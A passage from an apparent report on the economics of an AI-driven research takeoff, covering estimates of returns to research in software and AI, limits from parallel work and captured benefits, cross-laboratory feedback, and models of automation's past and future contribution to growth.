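Erdil and colleagues also object that US productivity and research effort rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 66 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They estimate r at 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06, but only by assuming that λ is above zero. The data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, though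 their reasons have to come from outside these data. Anyone who rejects it has good reason to accept a low r for the economy as a whole.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues apply the same equation to five kinds of software. They measure progress mainly by efficiency, for example how much less computing a program needs to reach the same standard. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, they instead measure how much less practice the system needs. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits. The last column of the table is 1/r, which e must exceed for growth to accelerate.

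| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 | 0.93 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 0.63 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.28 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess.

Chess has by far the best data. The series contains 255 measurements of the strength of Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013, and a daily count of the tests they ran on new versions. Even so, the estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing one by the other gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. This shortcut fails because λ is low in chess and testing did not grow steadily. The careful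 estimate also has a weakness, because volunteers may run more tests when progress looks promising, which would make testing partly a result of progress as well as a cause.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they estimated the number of researchers by counting people with papers in a database. The SAT figure is especially rough. A paper had found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms doubled in performance every two years, as computer chips did. A single growth rate can't show whether Jones's equation describes a field at all, and they call these results tentative.

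Forethought's researchers give the most weight to the vision estimate of 1.4 and then make three adjustments, none of which comes from a measurement. Better ways of running and instructing a trained model multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Efficiency figures also leave out new abilities, and counting these might raise r by another factor of two. The researchers' best guess for AI software is therefore about 1 to 4. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed, because researchers in the past could run more experiments every year and look for easy ideas at each new scale of computing.

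The reduced range for r includes values above and below 1, so full automation might or might not start a takeoff. The range is much less favourable to augmentation, because a tool with an e of 0.5 would need an r above 2 to start a takeoff, which is outside the range.

Ho and Whitfill, in their essay calling for experiments, explain why such estimates could be wrong in either direction. They estimate r for language models by counting papers on the subject, and get a central value higher than the one for vision. But this count leaves out work in other fields that language models benefit from. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection between layers that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count that included university research would probably show effort growing more slowly, which would raise the estimate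 of r.

Ho and Whitfill's other method uses OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training tripled. They give computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, which makes r just under 1. This method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders, which is the opposite of the gap in the paper count for language models.

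The weight on computing power has a further consequence. If AI did all the thinking but the number of chips stayed fixed, only the remaining third of research effort would respond. In the simplest case, the Cobb-Douglas mix, e would then be about 0.33 even under full automation, and r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill find that this puts all their estimates below the threshold. (Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for fixed hardware, so combining it with an e of 0.33 would count the shortage of chips twice.)

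More recently, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that r for AI is about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments all roughly triple every year. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, which imply values of r well below and well above 1. If research effort triples every year, progress of 1.5-fold a year gives an r of 0.4, and progress of tenfold a year gives 2.1. The slow rate is for training small models and the fast one covers improvements of every kind, so part of the disagreement is about what to count as an algorithm.

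The slow rate comes from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the algorithms used to train large models improved faster, by about 2.5-fold a year. If new algorithms help mainly on larger computers, a laboratory running the loop without adding chips would soon have better algorithms than it could use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. If so, researchers who expected no more chips might find different good ideas.

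### Felten's argument from chess

Computer scientist Edward Felten reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially, but the playing strength of chess programs had risen only linearly. Felten measured strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design the next one.

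In that case the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine a million times as intelligent as the first would improve only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent. Intelligence after time T would be proportional to T × log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. In the toolmaker's equation, k would fall towards zero, and each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know, and he argued that people who predict an explosion have to explain why it doesn't.

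Data on the chess program Stockfish allow a test of whether each improvement is harder than the last. Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of 100 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, meaning that the program can play as well as before with half the computing. If Stockfish's Elo rises in a straight line, its efficiency therefore grows exponentially. The feedback loop depends on which of these two measures research effort follows.

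Suppose doubling a program's efficiency doubles the research effort going into the next version (e = 1). The Stockfish estimates of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β then give a k of about 0.92. Growth still slows, as Felten expected, but each doubling takes only 6% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, the next doubling would take less than twice as long as the first. This is much faster than linear growth, and given the standard error on r, its value could be 1 or slightly more.

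Felten's example is another reason to doubt Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But as a forecast, it depends on assuming a logarithmic relationship, and chess gives little reason to expect one in AI research. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so it has twice as many AI researchers. Felten's assumption would be more accurate if the extra copies had little useful work to do.

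### Research that people can't do in parallel

Trammell (2026) wrote *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* for Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. The report starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

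Jones's equation allows for some duplication of research through λ, but it sets no upper limit on how much extra effort can speed up progress. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, a thousand times the research effort makes progress about 15 times as fast, and a million times the effort makes it more than 200 times as fast. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell asks readers to picture engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, and some steps can't begin until others have finished.

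Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, the means of dividing up research and combining the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

This weakens the usual inference from past growth. Trammell thinks researchers were normally the scarce input in the past. Estimates of r from those years come from fields that could put added researchers to use, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if automation multiplied researchers faster than a field could find work for them.

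The correction can only weaken the case for an explosion. If past research had an r below 1, the loop on fixed inputs does not explode in Trammell's model either. If r was above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. An explosion happens as usual if this technology keeps up with the number of researchers, and more slowly if it lags behind them but still outpaces the rising difficulty of research. If the technology improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation makes growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

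A limit on parallel work reduces e × r by lowering e. Suppose r is 2 and AI does all the research, but each 1% improvement in the software lets a laboratory use only 0.4% more research effort at once. Once the laboratory reaches that limit, e is 0.4 and e × r is 0.8, so growth slows however many AI researchers it can run.

Experiments account for part of the limit. Training a model involves a long series of calculations that each depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more training runs side by side but can't shorten every run indefinitely. On the related worry about training time, Forethought replies that a laboratory can use some of each efficiency gain to speed up its runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory can cut its runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for better models. Forethought expects long training runs to delay an explosion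 rather than prevent one, which is reasonable as long as a smaller or shorter run can still produce a better researcher.

The other part of the limit is coordination. A million AI researchers would face Lambert's shortage of useful tasks for agents on a larger scale, and they would also have to learn from each other's results. Machines have some advantages, because new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together when machines replace people. But he shares Lambert's worry that the copies are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, although he expects AI teams to become more varied eventually.

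Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Better AI could also improve judgement about what to study, which would help even if the number of researchers stayed the same. For augmentation, the limit matters most when a tool gives each person a large team of agents to direct, because a tool that only helps the same people work faster adds no researchers who need separate tasks.

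Nobody has measured how quickly the limit on parallel research rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Keeping the time short would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far investment in it can raise the limit.

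## Who captures the benefits, and whether they are reinvested

Researchers cost money, whether they are people or AI agents running on rented chips. Without outside funding, a feedback loop can add researchers only if the tool's benefits bring in the money to pay for them.

Suppose the toolmaker sells a new lathe that will save a parts factory $100,000 over its working life. She charges $40,000 more for it than for her old model, so the factory gains $60,000. Other factories buy the same lathe, and competition soon forces this one to cut its prices, which passes $45,000 of its gain to its customers. The toolmaker spends half of her $40,000 on extra steel and labour, which leaves $20,000 for designing the next lathe. Her *captured share*, the fraction of a tool's benefits that the people who improve it can spend on improving it again, is 20%.

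Then a rival copies the design, and competition brings the extra charge down to $22,000. That leaves her $2,000 per lathe, a captured share of 2%. The lathe still saves as much as before, but almost all of the benefit now goes to people who don't design lathes.

Some benefits help the lathe maker build her next lathe even if she isn't paid for them. She uses the current lathe to build it, so she works faster (the tool elasticity e) no matter who gets the money. The rival who copied her may find an improvement that she can copy. Users sometimes improve a tool themselves, as volunteers do with the chess engine Stockfish, and a captured share measured in dollars doesn't include their work.

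### Newman's manufacturing company

Steve Newman, who later wrote the critique of *AI 2027*, made the case about money in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He tells a parable about a small manufacturing company whose owner hires engineers to find cheaper ways of making things. Costs fall, sales and profits rise, and the owner puts the profits back into research. The company ends up making everything on Earth, then colonizes other planets, and even makes some progress on lower back pain. (Robin Hanson imagined a toolmaking firm along similar lines.)

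Many companies reinvest their profits in research, but none has set off runaway growth. Newman suggests this is because a dollar of research may bring back less than a dollar. In his example, a company spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. That is a 6% annual return, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself. If the company had borrowed the $5 million at 8%, the savings would not have covered the interest. Another 3% improvement would save about $291,000 a year, because annual costs would already have fallen to $9.7 million.

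The return depends heavily on the size of the company. A manufacturer with costs of $100 million a year would save $3 million a year from the same discovery and recover its money in 20 months. If ten companies of the original size make widgets and all of them copy the new process, together they also save $3 million a year. That is a 60% return on the research, but the company that paid for it still gets only 6%. Research can therefore be a poor investment for one firm but an excellent one for its industry, because the firm captures only part of the savings.

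The parable is weaker as historical evidence. Companies stop growing for many reasons, including competition law, limited markets and the difficulty of managing very large organizations, so their failure to take over the world is little evidence of whether their research was profitable.

### How much innovators keep

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, found that the profits American firms make by keeping some of the returns from their innovations were a tiny fraction of what society gained from technological advance. In a 2004 version of the work, he put the share at about 2.2%. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, cite it as around 3%, which is slightly too high but doesn't affect the argument.

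Competition explains most of this. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich until other alchemists learned it too. Gold would then cost little more than lead, but everyone who wanted gold would still be better off.

The 2.2% figure probably understates the share of gains that companies keep from their own research, because the total includes gains their research didn't produce. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an official estimate that privately funded R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, out of a total of about 0.8. Other sources of growth included public research, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods. If all the innovators' profits came from the quarter of gains due to private R&D, they kept nearly 9% of what their own research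 produced. The calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but the share is still small.

Productive research can pay for itself even if its funder captures only a small share of the benefits. A $5 million project that creates $500 million of benefits needs a captured share of just 1%. Newman's project saves so little that the company would need to keep all the savings for more than 16 years to recover its cost. We can't tell from a low captured share alone that a loop lacks money, because that also depends on how much benefit each dollar of research creates.

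Epoch AI also concludes that because companies keep little of the value R&D creates, they have less reason to use AI for R&D and more reason to sell it for ordinary work, on which the US economy spends about 20 times as much as on research labour. This is plausible for most companies but less convincing for an AI company, which can keep a better training method secret and use it in its next model. Such a company can also spend what it earns from selling AI for ordinary office work on AI research, so the two uses don't have to compete.

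### What users of generative AI gain

The best recent evidence on who captures the benefits of AI comes from surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The proportion who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average *consumer surplus* from a month's access, which is the value people get beyond what they pay.

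| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value | about $3 | about $11 |
| US users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

They compare this with a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. If the total benefit is that spending plus the July 2025 surplus, users got 89% of it and the makers got 11%, before paying for chips and staff. Collis, one of the co-authors, found a similar split for 2024 using American figures for both surplus and revenue. The surplus was $97 billion and revenue was about $7 billion, so users got roughly 93%. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson that gives the same figures and names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic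 and Google as the sellers.

These percentages are uncertain. The surplus estimate comes from answers to a hypothetical question, and people may exaggerate when no money changes hands. But the estimate could also be too low, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation values their access at no more than that. The revenue figure leaves out businesses, which both pay for AI and gain from it, so including them could raise or lower the makers' share.

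A few heavy users account for much of the average value, which is about ten times the median in the 2026 survey. A price that suits them drives other users away, but this can't be the main reason companies collect so little. In Collis's figures for 2024, 27.5% of users preferred keeping AI to receiving $150 a month. A single company that owned every AI tool and charged those users $150 a month would have taken in about $41 billion a year, almost six times the actual revenue. The true figure would be lower, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

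Competition is a better explanation. The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, but a customer who leaves one company can go to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference among the values that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude reported, and they suspect that typical users find the tools easy to swap. If so, a company can charge only for what its tool does better than the nearest alternative, however much people value having AI.

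Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks these surveys, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users. A rising surplus doesn't show whether the makers' share is rising or falling, and the strength of the loop depends heavily on that share.

### A share that stays constant, and a share that shrinks

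The following short model is original to this report. It starts from the toolmaker's equation and adds the assumption that she pays for research out of the benefits she captures.

Let A be the quality of her lathes and suppose their total benefit to everyone grows as A^v, so that v is the percentage rise in benefits that follows a one percent improvement. If c is her captured share, her research budget is c × A^v. Assume that she can hire engineers and buy equipment at constant prices. Better lathes also multiply what each engineer gets done by A^e, as before. Putting both into Jones's equation gives

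rate of improvement = (c × A^v × A^e)^λ × A^(1 − β) = c^λ × A^(1 − β + λ(e + v))

The feedback strength is now k = 1 − β + λ(e + v), which does not depend on the captured share c. If c is constant, it affects only the factor in front, which sets the speed of growth, as g does in the original equation.

With the earlier values (β = 1.3, λ = 1 and e = 0.8), k was 0.5 when her research budget was fixed. If v is 0.6 and she reinvests a constant share, whether 20% or 2%, k rises to 1.1 and her progress accelerates.

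Now let the share shrink as the lathes improve and spread, so that each one percent improvement lowers c by m percent. Her budget then grows as A^(v − m), and

k = 1 − β + λ(e + v − m)

With m = 0.3, k is 0.8 and growth slows. The table compares the three cases for a starting speed at which the first workshop takes five years to double the quality of its lathes.

| Captured share | k | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Share after three doublings |
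|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 20% | 1.1 | 5.0 years | 4.7 years | 4.4 years | 20% |
| Constant at 2% | 1.1 | 50 years | 47 years | 44 years | 2% |
| Shrinking from 20% | 0.8 | 5.6 years | 6.4 years | 7.3 years | 11% |

The workshop with a 2% share is accelerating, but its second doubling won't come within its owner's lifetime. In practice, a small constant share can matter as much as a low k, even though it doesn't affect the threshold for takeoff. A small share causes less delay when extra research effort brings diminishing returns. With λ at 0.5, cutting the share to a tenth would slow progress to about a third of its former pace.

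Unlike the second workshop, the third slows down, even though it keeps more money throughout. The slowdown lasts only as long as the share keeps falling. If rivals catch up and the share settles at 2%, m returns to zero and k to 1.1, but at a much lower speed. If m were as large as v, the budget would stop growing and k would return to 0.5.

The model's weakest assumption is that prices stay fixed. One workshop can double its staff without raising engineers' wages, but if every workshop tries to, wages rise and much of the extra money buys no extra research. For an industry that employs most of the specialists in its field, v should therefore be smaller than an estimate based on sales figures, at least until more people have trained for the work. The model also keeps e at 0.8, which is optimistic for a tool that speeds up only part of the job.

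### Revenue, investors and computing power

Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop in their models of AI. More capable AI produces more output, which pays for the computing power and data that make the next AI more capable. Output can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company.

In their model, growth accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1:

- **The core loop.** Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. This term is the e × r of the earlier condition.
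- **Spending on training.** Revenue buys chips and data for training. This raises capability even if the algorithms never improve.
- **Spending on research.** Revenue buys chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms.

The last two terms are proportional to a single elasticity, y, the percentage rise in output that follows a one percent rise in capability. In an invented example, the core loop contributes 0.6, y is 0.5, and the two kinds of spending contribute 0.25 and 0.2. The total is 1.05, so growth accelerates even though the core loop alone is well below 1. If y were half as large, the spending terms would halve too and the total would be about 0.83.

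This condition assumes that companies reinvest a constant share of revenue, so that their purchases of computing power and data keep pace with output. If a 1% rise in revenue led to only 0.7% more purchases, the spending terms would shrink to 70% of their size, and the total would drop from 1.05 to about 0.92. A shrinking share therefore has the same effect here as in the toolmaker's workshop.

The evidence on y is very different for the economy and for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Meanwhile, the revenue of AI companies has been roughly tripling every year. The loop through GDP therefore looks weak at present, while the loop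 through an AI company's own sales could be strong. However, revenue growth is a poor measure of y because it also reflects price changes, marketing and customers who are only now discovering what AI could already do. The wider loops are also slower than the core loop, which is partly why the paper's numerical estimate leaves them out.

Current revenue does not limit what AI companies spend, because outside investors provide most of the money. A company can show investors an impressive model and raise billions of dollars before many customers have paid for it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that y could instead be read as the extra budget a better model brings in from sales and fundraising together. The loop could then be strong even if the company captures only a tiny share of the benefits.

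Investors fund the company because they are betting that it will eventually capture a good part of the benefits as profit. If it does, they will have paid early for research that sales would have funded later. If competition keeps passing the benefits to users, the investors lose money and the funding stops growing. Progress may speed up a great deal in the meantime, but this would not count as takeoff, because an outside subsidy is paying for some of the speedup.

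### When improvements leak to other laboratories

A benefit that escapes the toolmaker is lost to her workshop's loop, but it may not be lost to toolmaking as a whole. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how improvements that pass between laboratories can make a field accelerate even when no laboratory could accelerate alone.

He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In AI research, the question is whether an improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to replace it in the next round. The reproduction number is

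χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that potential that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ (in this formula) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 1.5, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the result is 0.75 and improvements die away. If the laboratory gets better at using what its AI produces and χ rises to 0.8, the result rises to 1.2 and improvements build up. This is e × r in different notation.

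In Burtsev's basic model, extra money and staff speed up research but don't change the reproduction number, just as a larger constant share doesn't change k. A longer wait between one model and the next slows any acceleration but doesn't change the threshold either.

For several laboratories, he puts the numbers in a grid, with entries for the feedback each laboratory gets from its own improvements and for what it gains from each of the others. The joint reproduction number is the factor by which improvements across the whole group eventually grow in each round (the largest eigenvalue of the grid).

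Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and a cross-feedback of 0.4 from the other, and the first makes a discovery worth 100 units of extra progress. If they share nothing, the first laboratory gains 70 units in the next round, then 49, and the gains keep shrinking. If they share improvements, the next round brings 70 units at the first laboratory and 40 at the second, a total of 110. The round after that brings 65 and 56, a total of 121. The joint reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

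Burtsev also simulates larger groups. In a closed field, one laboratory starts exactly at the threshold, two others start below it, and they learn little from each other. In an open field, all three start below the threshold but learn a great deal from each other. The open field puts in a fifth less research effort than the closed one and takes longer to turn an improvement into a better model. Even so, it moves from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the closed field. He chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulations show only that an open field could reach superintelligence first.

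Two laboratories can use the same idea at once, but money spent by one is not available to the other. If copying cuts the profits that pay for research, and each laboratory's share keeps shrinking, its feedback on its own work may fall. In the two-laboratory example, each laboratory's own feedback of 0.7 and cross-feedback of 0.4 add up to 1.1. If its own feedback drops to 0.6, the total falls to 1. At 0.5 the total is 0.9, and the field slows down even though the laboratories still learn from each other. The cross-feedback of 0.4 also assumes that each laboratory finds things the other would otherwise lack, so it would be lower if both made the same discoveries at about the same time.

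Whether leaks help or hurt therefore depends on which effect is larger, and there is little direct evidence on either. Burtsev lists the transfer of improvements between organizations among the things researchers still need to measure. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, for example, leaves out this transfer.

Capture has a clearer effect on who benefits from an acceleration. After three rounds, 100 units of extra progress become about 133, both with the two leaky laboratories and with a secretive one that lets nothing out and whose own number is 1.1. The secretive laboratory has all 133, and its rival has none. The leaky laboratories have 68 and 65, so the one that made the discovery has almost lost its lead.

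## When partly automated research could still accelerate

Tools also spread into work that people used to do. In every example so far, the toolmaker's lathe only cuts metal, which leaves her 20 of the original 100 hours of work to do unassisted. If she adds a gauge that measures each part as it comes off the lathe, 15 of those 20 hours become assisted work, and the assisted share s rises from 80% to 95%. This raises the ceiling on her overall speed-up, 1/(1 − s), from 5 to 20. At an assisted share of 99%, the ceiling is 100.

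This is the best reply to the claim that tools for human researchers can't bring about a takeoff. Amdahl's law limits the speedup for a given s, but it doesn't prevent s from rising. The table shows how a higher s affects a toolmaker whose tools do their part of the work sixteen times as fast as at the start.

| Assisted share | Ceiling | Speed-up with tools 16 times as fast | Tool elasticity e |
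|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 20 | 9.1 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 100 | 13.9 | 0.86 |

A higher share also reverses the fall in e. With a return to research r of 2, the toolmaker's progress accelerated only until her lathe was four times as good. When it is 16 times as good, e × r has fallen to 0.4. The gauge raises e × r to 1.09, so her progress accelerates again. But e soon starts to fall again, and the acceleration ends when her tools are 19 times as good as the first ones. For her progress to keep accelerating, she has to keep finding more of her own work to hand over to tools.

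### How fast the remaining work has to shrink

Suppose the share of work left to people halves every five years, from 20% to 10% to 5%, and the tools are so fast that assisted work takes almost no time. Research effort is then about 1/(1 − s), so it doubles every five years with the same number of people. In Jones's equation, technology eventually grows r times as fast as research effort. With an r of 1.4, the central estimate for computer vision, technology doubles every 3.6 years. This growth is exponential, so the argument for sub-exponential growth fails here, but there is no takeoff because the doubling time doesn't shrink.

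Each halving of the work left to people automates fewer hours than the one before. The first automates 10 of the original 100 hours, the next 5, and the next 2.5. Growth can therefore stay steady while automation seems to be slowing down. But the remaining tasks are the ones that earlier tools couldn't do, so automating the last few hours may need more invention than automating the first ten.

For growth to accelerate, people's share of the work has to halve at shorter and shorter intervals, and something inside the loop has to cause this. Better technology could do it, because better tools can handle more kinds of work. In the steady case, technology doubles exactly r times between one halving and the next, so acceleration requires the share to halve in fewer than r doublings. If r is 1.4, the share has to halve before the technology becomes 2.6 times as good; if r is 2, before it becomes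 four times as good. If r is 1 or less, no rate of handover is fast enough, because research effort can't grow faster than the speed of the tools that do the work.

These figures assume that automated work can't substitute for the work people still do. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, each halving of people's share raises the ceiling fourfold instead of twofold, so a slower fall in that share would be enough for research to accelerate. There is little evidence on how quickly better AI takes over the remaining research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest modelling which tasks companies choose to automate as AI improves, but they leave this for future work.

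### Gradual and complete automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones found a similar pattern for a whole economy. They began with Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, which combines automated and human work in a Cobb-Douglas production function. If machines do a share α of the work and technology improves at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − α). Raising α from a third to a half increases growth from 1.5g to 2g. US growth was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although the model implies that two centuries of automation should have sped it up.

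Aghion and colleagues solved this by setting σ below 1. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Spending moves to the work that is still expensive. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines start by making nothing and then take over a constant fraction of the remaining goods every year. The economy grows at a steady exponential rate. People make an ever smaller fraction of the goods, but they still earn about two thirds of total income because the few things they make are essential and costly.

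In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarize earlier findings that growth can become explosive if AI does every task in producing both goods and ideas. If people still do some essential tasks, those tasks can prevent an explosion. Aghion and colleagues describe a way AI could slow growth. If some steps in research still need people, and AI makes it easier to take business away from innovators, people may have less reason to innovate.

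They assumed the pace of automation in their example rather than deriving it. They wrote that economists did not know enough to say how research effort turns into automated tasks. The example therefore shows what follows from a constant pace of automation, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will automate tasks at a constant pace.

### What past automation contributed

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They divide the economy into tasks and assume that firms use people or machines for each task, whichever costs less. In their model, every task is necessary and σ is 0.5. They call the tasks *weak links*, because strengthening one link in a chain does little good while the others stay weak. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while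 a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

In this set-up, a firm switches a task to machines when they cost the same as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm gains afterwards, because the machines improve faster than people would have.

Official statistics cover productivity and the shares of income that go to labour and capital, but not the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. According to the tool, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and have since taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

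The rest is arithmetic. In the January 2026 version of the paper, it runs as follows for private business between 1950 and 2023:

- The productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.4% a year.
- Automation raises this figure because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, taking over 1.7% of their tasks adds about 3.4 points.
- That leaves about −0.9% a year, after rounding, for people getting better at their tasks and for everything else. This is an upper limit.
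- Total factor productivity nonetheless grew by 1.2% a year. Improving machines must have supplied the difference of about 2.1 points.
- Machines accounted for 35% of costs, so to supply 2.1 points they must have improved about 6 points a year faster than people did.

One step requires the further assumption that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as complex calculations, are often easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and seeing, are often hard for machines.

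Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. In the newer version of their paper, they find that 87% of private-business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because machines would have become much better at work that hardly anyone needed more of. Capital's share of income corresponds to the toolmaker's tool elasticity e, because it determines how much a 1% improvement in machines raises output. In the January version, capital's share was 42% in 2023, but with automation frozen in 1950 it would have been no more than 0.4%.

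The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The January version put the loss at 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. It also put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more a year in nearly every sector, compared with at least 3 in the newer version. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that loss drops to 45%. A summary of a talk on the research from the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy attributes around half of past growth to automation. All these figures assume that machines and people would have kept improving at their actual rates under the freeze, although inventors would surely have changed what they worked on.

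If the finding is right, most past growth came from the rise in the assisted share, which weakens any argument against rapid growth that holds that share fixed. But the same history contains no lasting acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that many major technologies of the last 150 years also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments, and that none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. All of them may have been needed just to keep growth at about 2% a year. People's share of the tasks, falling at 1.7% a year, takes about 41 years to halve, which was evidently too slow to set off a takeoff.

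### Slow and fast simulations

Jones and Tonetti projected future growth using a model in which better machines take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5% a year or more in every scenario they consider. But it accelerates so slowly that output is only 4% higher by 2040 than with constant growth, and only 19% higher by 2060. These figures come from the January version and, according to its first page, are likely to change.

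Whether machines take over the last few tasks makes little difference to output per person in the first 75 years of these simulations. In one scenario, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth finally falls to the slow rate at which people improve at them. If the simulations are right, growth figures won't show for decades which outcome lies ahead.

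A simpler calculation shows why σ matters. Suppose AI did all the cognitive work that now makes up a third of GDP, infinitely well and at no cost, while everything else stayed the same. GDP would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple if σ were 0.75. A 50% gain within a decade would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, which is enormous by historical standards, but growth would then return to its old rate. Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence that σ is below 1. Computing power has grown explosively since 2000, yet computers' share of income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

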